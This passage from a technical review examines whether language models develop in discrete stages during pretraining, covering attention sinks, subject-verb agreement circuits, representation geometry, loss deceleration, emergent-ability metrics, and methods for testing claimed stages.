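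A threshold can also make a slow change look sudden. If a hundred heads gradually rise together from 25 to 35 times the baseline, they all enter the count at nearly the same time. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) instead tracked the average ratio for heads that end up as sinks. In OLMoE, this average rose from 30 to 187 between 419 and 838 billion tokens, which Xu calls a phase transition. The head count for the same model changes gradually. A sharp change in only one of the two measures is weak evidence of a stage. The two OLMoE checkpoints are also even further apart than OLMo 1B's.

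In the same study, Xu tested when these heads start to matter by setting their outputs to zero at earlier checkpoints and comparing the damage with that from disabling five random sets of heads. After 2 billion tokens, the heads in OLMo 1B that later became sinks attended to the first token at only 0.6 times the baseline, yet disabling them reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than disabling random heads did. In Pythia 1B, these heads were not clearly important at 0.5 billion tokens, but disabling them was harmful at 2.1 billion, also before the attention pattern formed.

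Xu concludes that the function comes before the pattern. A simpler explanation is that the heads were doing something else at the time. Three of Pythia 1B's early induction heads later became sinks, and disabling them harmed induction while they still performed it. The controls are also uncertain. By the count above, 74 of Pythia 1B's 128 heads end as sinks, which leaves 54, too few for a random control set of the same size. The test must therefore have covered only some of the sinks or used smaller control sets. Five control sets also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

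The later sharpening of the pattern had no clear effect on performance. When the ratio in OLMoE rose sixfold, the effect of disabling the heads only fell from 6.1 to 5.8 standard deviations. There is little reason to expect a change like this to show up in the total loss.

In all three models, sinks first appeared in the middle layers and never formed in the first two layers. The order in which sinks and induction heads appeared is less consistent. Xu places sink formation 10 to 20 times later than induction in OLMo 1B and OLMoE, but this compares the first few induction heads with the point when half of all heads are sinks. Nine of OLMoE's heads were already sinks at the first public checkpoint, which is also where its induction heads first appear. In Pythia 1B, sinks and induction heads both appeared between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens in Xu's main series.

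Only OLMo 1B shows a clear gap between the two onsets, and its dates conflict. Xu reports a first sink at 10 billion tokens in one passage, but no sinks at 23 or 52 billion in other passages. Xu also states that no head ever stopped being a sink.

### Subject–verb agreement

Learning subject-verb agreement is a better candidate for a brief change. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested whether models prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A model scored on a pair only if it got both sentences right. They studied Pythia 1B and ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different random seeds.

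At step 512, or 1.07 billion tokens, every model favoured the singular verb regardless of the subject, and all scored below 2 per cent. By step 2,000, or 4.19 billion tokens, Pythia 1B scored 99.0 per cent and the ten smaller models had a median of 96.9 per cent. By the end of training, these scores had fallen slightly, to 94.8 and 91.7 per cent. The models learned subject-verb agreement within about 1 per cent of their training and largely kept it.

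The change recurs in ten runs of one size, which is stronger evidence of recurrence than there is for most results on large models. It is less certain that the change is sharp, because the only public checkpoint between the two checkpoints is step 1,000, and the scoring rule exaggerates the jump. A model that always prefers the singular scores zero until it switches to preferring the plural after plural subjects, no matter how much its preference for the singular weakens before then.

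To find out which components produce the behavior, Yao and colleagues used a graded measure. The agreement gap G is the average log-ratio of the probability of the right verb to that of the wrong one. They defined two scores for a group of components:

necessity = (G − G_average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

G_average is the gap after replacing the components' activity with its average over many sentences. G_swapped is the gap after replacing it with their activity on the matching sentence with the other grammatical number. G_other is the unmodified model's gap on that other sentence, measured with the same pair of verbs in the same order. For example, the fully trained Pythia 1B has a gap of 3.48, and −3.48 on the other sentence. The team selected 18 neurons and one attention head. Averaging their activity reduced the gap to 0.76, a necessity of 78 per cent. Swapping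 it moved the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83 per cent.

The model first performed the task with a different circuit. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about grammatical number from the subject to the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so. No model the team examined had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. As with induction heads, the ability stabilized long before the set of heads responsible for it did.

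The number of neurons involved also fell, though less steadily than the word "sparsification" suggests. Pythia 1B needed about 42 neurons at the subject's position to reach 50 per cent on both scores at step 8,000, about 21 at step 18,000 and about 41 at step 50,000. The team estimated these numbers by interpolating between powers of two, so some of the variation may be error. The neurons themselves changed less than their number, since 20 of the 21 at step 18,000 were also among the 41 at step 50,000.

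Two of the smaller models showed sharp increases in the number of neurons needed, at steps 83,000 and 123,000, exactly when their training loss spiked. These jumps were specific to individual runs, but the slow reorganisation recurs across runs. It resembles the development of function-vector heads, which also strengthen over much of training, and perhaps that of concept induction heads, whose formation nobody has dated precisely.

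### Representation geometry and learned features

Some researchers look for stages in the model's internal vectors instead of in particular abilities. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, recorded the vector that the last layer produces for the final token of each text. They then measured how many directions these vectors use:

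effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variance that lies along direction i. If the vectors vary equally along two directions, the effective rank is 2. If 90 per cent of the variance lies along one of them, it is about 1.4.

In Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion, the effective rank first fell quickly, then grew two- to threefold, and later declined again. The loss fell almost steadily throughout. The intermediate layers showed the same sequence. OLMo-2-7B also showed signs of further growth and decline in rank late in its longer training.

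Like the n-gram phases, these phases end at turning points. The first phase coincides with the learning-rate warm-up, so its end may reflect the schedule instead of a change in what the model is learning. Varying only the length of the warm-up would test this.

Li and colleagues also reproduced the sequence in a small linear model trained to classify its inputs. The final compression occurred only when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer internal dimensions than classes. In this model, gradient descent first separates the common classes and later fits the rare ones into directions it already uses. Effective rank therefore rises and falls without a circuit like induction, in which the development of one part depends on another.

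The geometry and n-gram phases may be the same slow process. During the expansion, Pythia's predictions became more similar to the n-gram statistics of the training data, and the similarity levelled off or declined slightly afterwards. The n-gram model relied on four tokens or fewer about 72 per cent of the time, so the comparison mostly reflects short phrases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly at about the time the similarity levelled off. Li and colleagues describe these links as mainly correlational, which seems right, since a model could learn facts at that point for reasons unrelated to the geometry.

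Studies of learned features show a similar pattern, but with less precise timing. A crosscoder is a small network that describes the activity of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, so researchers can see when each feature becomes active. Using crosscoders, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that most features begin to form around a specific point, with more complex ones appearing later. In the conference abstract, they relate this to two stages, which they call statistical learning and feature learning.

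We would expect features to start forming together in a discrete stage, but they can also do so in a slow process. If thousands of features start together and each takes most of training to mature, only their start is abrupt. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes slow change of this kind in Pythia. Features that detect particular tokens gradually give way to more abstract ones, such as detectors for nouns derived from verbs, even after accuracy has stopped improving.

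That study compared pairs and triplets of checkpoints, some as far apart as 1 and 286 billion tokens, so it can't show how abruptly features change. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction also raised the loss, by up to 0.2 nats in most cases and by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were very far apart. The jump in the in-context learning score is about that size, so a crosscoder could miss a change of similar importance.

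### Loss deceleration

*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a candidate discrete change defined by the total loss. Early in training, the loss abruptly starts to improve more slowly, which the paper calls loss deceleration. On log-log axes, the loss curve looks like two straight lines that meet at a bend.

Larger models reach a lower loss before the bend and improve faster after it, which the team describes as scale mitigating the transition. If so, deceleration should be less of a problem in very large runs, although a milder bend could still be abrupt.

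Straight lines on logarithmic axes need a careful comparison with smooth alternatives. Suppose the loss is L = E + A × T^(−α), where T is the number of training tokens and E is a minimum that training can't remove. The slope on the double logarithmic plot is then:

d ln L / d ln T = −α × (L − E) / L

With E = 2 nats, the slope is −0.75α at a loss of 8, −0.5α at 4 and −0.2α at 2.5, so the curve flattens smoothly by almost three quarters over this range. To establish a discrete change, the two-line description must fit closely spaced losses better than this kind of smooth curve does.

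Mircea and colleagues attribute the slowdown to "zero-sum learning", in which lowering the loss on one group of examples raises it on another. For example, an update might lower the loss on one text by 0.30 nats and raise it on another by 0.29, so the average improves by only 0.005. The same conflict appears on a small scale in the induction transition, when better copying makes "Potter" harder to predict.

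However, opposed updates would accompany almost any slowdown. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients for individual examples, so when the average becomes small while the individual gradients stay large, the individual gradients must largely cancel. Observing this cancellation therefore doesn't show that it caused the slowdown. A better test would be to reduce the conflict directly and check whether the bend moves or disappears.

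During a loss bump, the loss initially falls faster than expected, whereas deceleration is a slowdown. But a bump also ends with a slowdown, which could be mistaken for deceleration on a coarse loss curve. One-layer models and HAPAX models can help distinguish the two, because neither goes through the normal induction transition. If their loss decelerates at the usual point, deceleration and the bump are different events.

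### Changes that share the induction window

In Pythia, several changes fall at least partly between steps 512 and 2,000, or 1.07 and 4.19 billion tokens:

- The first strong induction head in the 1B model appears between steps 512 and 1,000.
- Heads that later become sinks start to matter between steps 256 and 1,000.
- The output matrix reorganises between about steps 512 and 1,600.
- Subject–verb agreement appears, mostly between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

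Previous-token heads are the most likely to be part of the induction transition. Xu found that at step 512 of Pythia 1B, these heads already attended to the preceding token 74 times as much as baseline, yet disabling them improved the loss. No induction head had passed Xu's threshold by then, which fits the account in which previous-token heads are useless until induction heads can use their output. But this is a single checkpoint from one run, and the heads could instead have depended on some other circuit that had not yet formed.

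The early importance of heads that later become sink heads probably also overlaps with the induction transition, because some of them were induction heads at the time. Their attention to the first token develops later, separately and much more slowly.

Subject-verb agreement seems to emerge near the induction transition but as a separate event. At step 1,000, Pythia 1B had a strong induction head but still chose the wrong verb in He and colleagues' example, apparently because its output matrix lagged behind its internal state. Agreement also doesn't obviously require copying, since the HAPAX model formed plurals better than the ordinary model. Testing the HAPAX checkpoints for agreement at 100-step intervals would show directly whether it appears on time without the induction transition.

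Learning-rate warm-up could make unrelated changes happen close together. If Pythia's learning rate was still rising, an ability that needed twice as much accumulated learning rate as another would appear after only 1.4 times as many steps. All Pythia models share one schedule, so finding the same coincidence at several sizes doesn't rule this out.

The remaining candidates either extend well beyond this window or lack a precise date. The n-gram phases begin before it, and in most models the three predictors account for at least half of the variance after the first 32 steps. Geometric compression and the reorganisation of the agreement circuit continue long after it. Loss deceleration comes early enough to overlap with it, but researchers would need to measure both loss deceleration and induction-head formation in the same run to tell whether they coincide.

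The table includes the induction transition for comparison and leaves out stages found only in very small models. "B" stands for billion.

| Candidate | Largest model | Resolution | Sharp or gradual | Seen in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction transition | 13B parameters | 0.21B tokens in 1B models, about 2B or coarser at 13B | Sharp where resolved | Yes in small models, uncertain at 13B |
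| N-gram phases | 12B | Pythia's public checkpoints at best for models above 410 million parameters | Consistent order, probably gradual | No matching feature reported |
| Attention-sink pattern | 7B in total, 1B active | 147B tokens at OLMo 1B's jump | Unresolved in OLMo 1B, gradual elsewhere by head count | No matching feature reported |
| Agreement behavior | 1B | One public checkpoint inside the rise | Sharp, within 3.1B tokens | No matching feature reported |
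| Agreement circuit after step 2,000 | 1B | Thousands of steps | Mostly gradual | Only at loss spikes in two runs |
| Geometry phases | 12B | Public Pythia and OLMo-2 checkpoints | Probably gradual, with clear turning points | No, the loss falls almost steadily |
| Learned features | Pythia family | Up to 285B tokens between compared checkpoints | Common start reported, later change gradual | No matching feature reported |
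| Loss deceleration | Several sizes | Depends on how often the loss is logged | Reported as abrupt, milder in larger models | Yes, by definition |

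## Why a sharp change can leave the loss curve smooth

The induction transition can show up in the training loss because copying earlier text helps predict tokens in nearly every long passage. Most other abilities help with far fewer tokens. A model could learn one of them within a few steps without visibly changing the loss curve, so the lack of a second bump is weak evidence against a second stage.

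### One token in ten thousand

Suppose a model suddenly learns something that helps it predict one token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens falls by 3 nats, enough to raise the probability of the right token from 0.04 to 0.8. The mean loss falls by only 0.0003 nats. In the induction transition, the in-context learning score rises by at least 0.25 nats, and with a context of 8,192 tokens the gain applies to about 94 per cent of positions. The mean loss therefore falls by roughly 0.24 nats, nearly 800 times as much as in the first example.

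The logged training loss is too noisy to show a drop of 0.0003 nats. If single-token losses have a standard deviation of about 3 nats, the average over a Pythia batch of 2.1 million tokens varies by about 0.002 nats from step to step, seven times the drop. Comparing the average loss over the 100 steps before the change with the average over the 100 steps after it reduces the noise only to about the size of the drop.

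The loss is also falling for other reasons. If it drops by 0.1 nats with each doubling of training, it falls by 0.0014 nats between steps 10,000 and 10,100 anyway, almost five times the gain. Testing every checkpoint on the same passages removes much of the noise but not this decline. A small test set may also contain no tokens that the ability affects. Olsson and colleagues computed their loss curves on 10,000 tokens, which would contain one affected token on average and none about 37 per cent of the time.

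A 3-nat improvement would have to affect one token in 60 to lower the mean loss by 0.05 nats, and few abilities matter that often. Measuring the loss on the affected tokens alone would show the full 3-nat change, but this requires knowing which tokens they are.

### How many small steps add up

If a model learns thousands of things abruptly at different times, the average loss can still fall smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn in this way. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate units, called quanta, and that a model has either learned a unit or not. Models learn the most useful units first, and the share of predictions that depend on the k-th unit follows a power law:

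pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

If every unit lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it, a model that knows the first n units has a loss of:

L = L∞ + constant × n^(−α)

L∞ is the loss once the model has learned every unit. If the time to learn a unit is inversely proportional to pₖ, the loss above L∞ falls as S^(−α/(α+1)), where S is the number of training steps. This is a smooth power law, even though the model learns each unit abruptly.

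The table shows an example with α = 0.4, in which the first unit takes T steps to learn. Each rise is assumed to last half as long as the model took to reach the midpoint of that rise. This is about the ratio in the two-part circuit model with starting strengths of 0.01.

| Unit | Time of midpoint | Drop in mean loss, relative to the first unit | Units rising at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | T | 100% | 1 |
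| 10th | 25T | 4% | 4 |
| 100th | 631T | 0.16% | 37 |
| 1,000th | 15,849T | 0.006% | About 375 |

The first three rises don't overlap, so they could show as separate bumps in the loss curve. Later rises are small and merge, so the rest of the curve would be smooth. A run in which the model learned a few things abruptly and everything else gradually would produce the same shape, so we can't use a smooth loss curve to decide between the two accounts.

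Michaud and colleagues confirmed that the mechanism can work in a toy task with 500 subtasks. Each input specified one subtask and supplied 100 bits, and the network had to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others, following a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) analyses the same effect mathematically in an idealised two-layer network, and notes that the combined loss is smooth only when there are many tasks.

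The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in finished Pythia models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several. The team calls this second group polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes, and suggests that each token in it draws on several units. But gradual learning would produce the same curves. The study also compared models of different sizes, so it doesn't show how any one model changed during training.

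The team also tried to find the units directly by grouping tokens for which the loss had similar gradients. They did this only in the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million non-embedding parameters, using 10,000 tokens that it predicted well. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the team puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this is only a weak test of the prediction.

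Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation, and that a sharp drop in loss for one token could be noise, since they had only one run at each size. The quantization model shows that a smooth loss curve could hide discrete steps, but it isn't evidence that this happens in large language models.

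### When a gradual change looks like a step

The opposite mistake is to see a sudden jump where the model improved steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models only because of how researchers score them. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, and its chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.95. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability raised to the tenth power, which is 0.1 per cent at 0.5, 2.8 per cent at 0.7 and 60 per cent at 0.95.

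A pass mark has an even stronger effect. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hidden score z grows smoothly with model size s, and the benchmark records only whether z exceeds a threshold τ:

z = a × log s + b

recorded result = 1 if z > τ, and 0 otherwise

The result jumps from 0 to 1 although z never jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but the algebra is the same if s is the number of training steps.

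This objection applies to several claims about stages. *Crosscoding Through Time* describes a phase transition in Pythia 1B between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, when the model's accuracy on BLiMP rose from about 50 to over 90 per cent. BLiMP pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones and scores each pair only as right or wrong, which can exaggerate the rise, as it can for subject–verb agreement. The model's internal activity also changed over this period, which the scoring rule can't explain. But the period covers 97 per cent of the first 4 billion tokens, so it isn't short compared with the training before it. The same objection applies to the counts of attention sinks.

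The induction transition appears to be a genuine discontinuity in small models, because the prefix-matching score and the in-context learning score are both continuous averages, and both rise quickly. Schaeffer says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", which is too strong as a general claim. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that the original mirage paper allowed for some genuine discontinuities.

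*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports other changes that still appear under finer measures than accuracy. It tested training checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and C-Eval, and measured accuracy, the probability of the right choice, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three measures began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level.

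This is good evidence that the models had to reach some level before they improved, but it doesn't show that they improved quickly. Their performance could have left chance level and then climbed steadily. Plotting against loss can also make a slow change look fast. If the loss falls by 0.1 nats each time the amount of training doubles, a rise that spans 0.1 nats on the plot takes as many tokens as all the training before it.

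Probabilities can also make a gradual change look sharp. If the log-odds of the right answer rise linearly from −6 to 6, its probability goes from 10 to 90 per cent in the middle 37 per cent of that time. The log-odds or the loss in nats are therefore also worth checking. If a change is gradual in every finer measure, it is reasonable to conclude that it is gradual, even if the accuracy curve looks sharp.

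*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists cases where the gap remains under continuous measures because runs with different random seeds fall into two clusters. Similarly, only two of six small networks learned induction in one of Reddy's experiments. An average over such runs could rise smoothly as more of them succeed, even if no individual run improves gradually.

### Grouping examples by how their loss changes

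Separating hidden steps from gradual learning requires breaking the average loss into parts. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, do this without choosing an ability in advance:

1. At regular checkpoints, they find the direction in the space of weights along which the loss curves most, leaving out directions they have already found.
2. For each token and direction, they estimate how much of the change in loss came from the model's movement along that direction.
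3. They add up these changes over training, which gives each token one curve per direction.
4. They group tokens whose curves have a similar shape.

For token x and direction b, the estimate between two checkpoints with weights θₜ and θₜ₊₁ is:

change in loss ≈ (b · ∇L(x)) × (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)) + a correction for curvature

The first factor is the slope of the loss along b, and the second is the distance the model moved along b.

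The team first trained a 9-million-parameter model to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that needed a carry. Only 51 per cent of the tokens in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent using the new method.

The team also reports that 35.5 per cent of the groups had a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. They date a breakthrough by finding where a curve f bends most:

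largest value over t of [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Such a point exists on any curve, as does the knot in a three-segment fit, so the 35.5 per cent doesn't measure how many groups changed abruptly. For a falling loss, the formula as printed also finds the end of a drop instead of its start. The figure was only 3.1 per cent with random directions, which could mean that random directions miss real changes or that high-curvature directions tend to produce late bends. Running the method on a model known to learn gradually would help to tell which.

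In the second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Some groups of tokens had a clear grammatical theme, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The loss curves for these groups changed suddenly along one direction, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

A single token can depend on several skills learned at different times, so its loss, like the average loss, could be a sum of steps. The team therefore separated directions as well as tokens. But the model's predictions for those tokens didn't jump, so the result is better evidence of a sudden change in part of the learning process than of a sudden new ability.

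Nobody has shown that this method works on a model with billions of parameters. The larger of the two models tested has 40 million parameters, 325 times fewer than Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model. Its checkpoints were 200 steps apart, or 1.6 million tokens, which is fewer tokens than Pythia processes in a single step. Kangaslahti and colleagues name the need for closely spaced checkpoints and the compute required to find the directions as the main obstacles. Random directions take much less compute and still produced a group that was 90 per cent carries, but using them revealed few late changes, which are the ones of interest in a large run.

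### The local learning coefficient

Another approach is to follow how tightly the loss constrains the model's weights. The loss landscape is the loss viewed as a function of all the weights. A point in it is degenerate if there are many ways to change the weights there without raising the loss. The local learning coefficient λ measures this by how quickly the volume V of nearby weights with almost the same loss shrinks as the tolerance ε gets smaller. Leaving out a logarithmic factor:

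V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For example, a model with two weights, x and y, might have a loss of x² + y². The region where the loss is below ε is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only x², y can take any value, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and λ = ½. A lower λ means more degeneracy and, roughly, a simpler model.

For a real network, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

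estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

The constant nβ sets how strongly the sampling favors weights with a low loss.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate in a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve and placed a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off, which gave five stages:

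| Steps | What the team found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predictions come to match the frequencies of token pairs |
| 900 to 6,500 | The model learns common phrases of three and four tokens and begins to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthen, while the coefficient falls |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and the in-context learning score improves |
| After 17,000 | No major change identified |

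Without measuring any attention head, the method found periods that correspond to known parts of the induction circuit. Similar divisions appeared with other random seeds. The fifth stage is still unexplained. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study that uses the same five stages, lists the main changes in that stage as undetermined.

However, the boundaries are pauses in a curve, and these can occur without anything changing quickly. The stage in which induction heads form lasts 8,500 steps, as long as all the training before it. These results support an ordered sequence of periods better than discrete stages in the stricter sense. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, although they think brief pauses might still separate them. They found the boundaries first and then looked for matching changes in behavior. They don't claim that other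 transformers develop in the same way.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) applied this method to much larger models in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They estimated the coefficient for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000. The coefficient rose smoothly in all but the smallest models, which had 14 to 70 million parameters.

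This is weak evidence that the stages disappear with size. The study's first checkpoint comes after induction heads have formed in Pythia, so it couldn't have detected the one transition that researchers already know about. The study was also designed to relate the coefficient to how far a model can be compressed, not to look for stages. And the coefficient covers the whole model, so a change in a few heads might barely affect it, just as a rare ability barely affects the average loss. Hoogland and colleagues expect the coefficient to show only large changes.

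The estimates are also uncertain. Urdshals and colleagues warn that they depend on the sampling settings and may be systematically wrong. However, the estimates rose almost linearly with the precision that the weights needed, over a wide range of checkpoints, which is a useful check on them. Computing time is less of an obstacle than reliability. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 graphics processor. If the time grows in proportion to size, 85 checkpoints of a 30-billion-parameter model would take about 1,300 processor-hours.

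### Testing a claimed stage in a large run

A developer who suspects that some ability appears in a discrete stage can test the claim as follows:

1. Choose the measure, the test tokens and the greatest width that would count as sharp before looking at any curves. The loss in nats on the tokens that need the ability is a good default. Choose these tokens by a written rule, because picking tokens whose loss dropped suddenly guarantees that their average will drop suddenly too.
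2. Save enough checkpoints for at least five to fall within that width. If the timing is unknown, compute the measure every 50 steps during training.
3. Repeat the run with different initial weights and a different data order. Three or more runs at a billion parameters are affordable for most developers of large models. At full size, it may be possible only to restart from a checkpoint before the change, with new data order.
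4. Vary the schedule. Warm-up and batch size can shift a transition, as they do for induction, and a drop in the learning rate can create one. If the change always follows such a drop when the developer moves it, the schedule is the likely cause.
5. Fit a smooth curve and a curve with a step to some of the checkpoints, and compare how well they predict the others.

Repeated runs also help identify faulty ones. Michaelov and colleagues excluded one of five seeds of a GPT-2 model because it had a known problem, which would have been harder to recognise without the other four. *The Ignition Index* (2026) used only one run per model size, with 19 checkpoints from each. It applied a statistical test for breaks in a score based on probing the model's layers, and found one at step 256 in Pythia 410M but none in Pythia 1.4B. With so few runs and checkpoints, the difference could be due to model size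 or to chance.

It is best to plot repeated runs separately, because averaging can hide a sharp change. If five runs jump abruptly at steps 10,000, 11,000, 12,000, 13,000 and 14,000 respectively, their average climbs gradually over 4,000 steps.

For the last step, the two curves could be:

smooth: g(t) = a + b × t^(−c)

with a step: g(t) + h / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/w))

Here h is the height of the step, t₀ its midpoint and w its width. The second curve has three extra constants, so it will nearly always match the checkpoints used for fitting at least as well as the first. It must also predict the held-out checkpoints better.

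Even if the second curve fits much better, whether the change is sharp depends on its width, w. The change takes about 4.4w training steps to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its full height. With t₀ = 20,000 and w = 200, this is 880 steps, or about 4 per cent of the training before the midpoint. With w = 5,000, it is 22,000 steps, so the change is gradual.

Holding out an entire run is a harder test. The developer fits the height and width to the other runs, allows only the midpoint to differ, and checks whether the curve matches the held-out run. The developer can also apply the procedure to randomly chosen groups of tokens to measure how often it finds a step by chance. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, testing 200 abilities would produce about two steps that don't exist.
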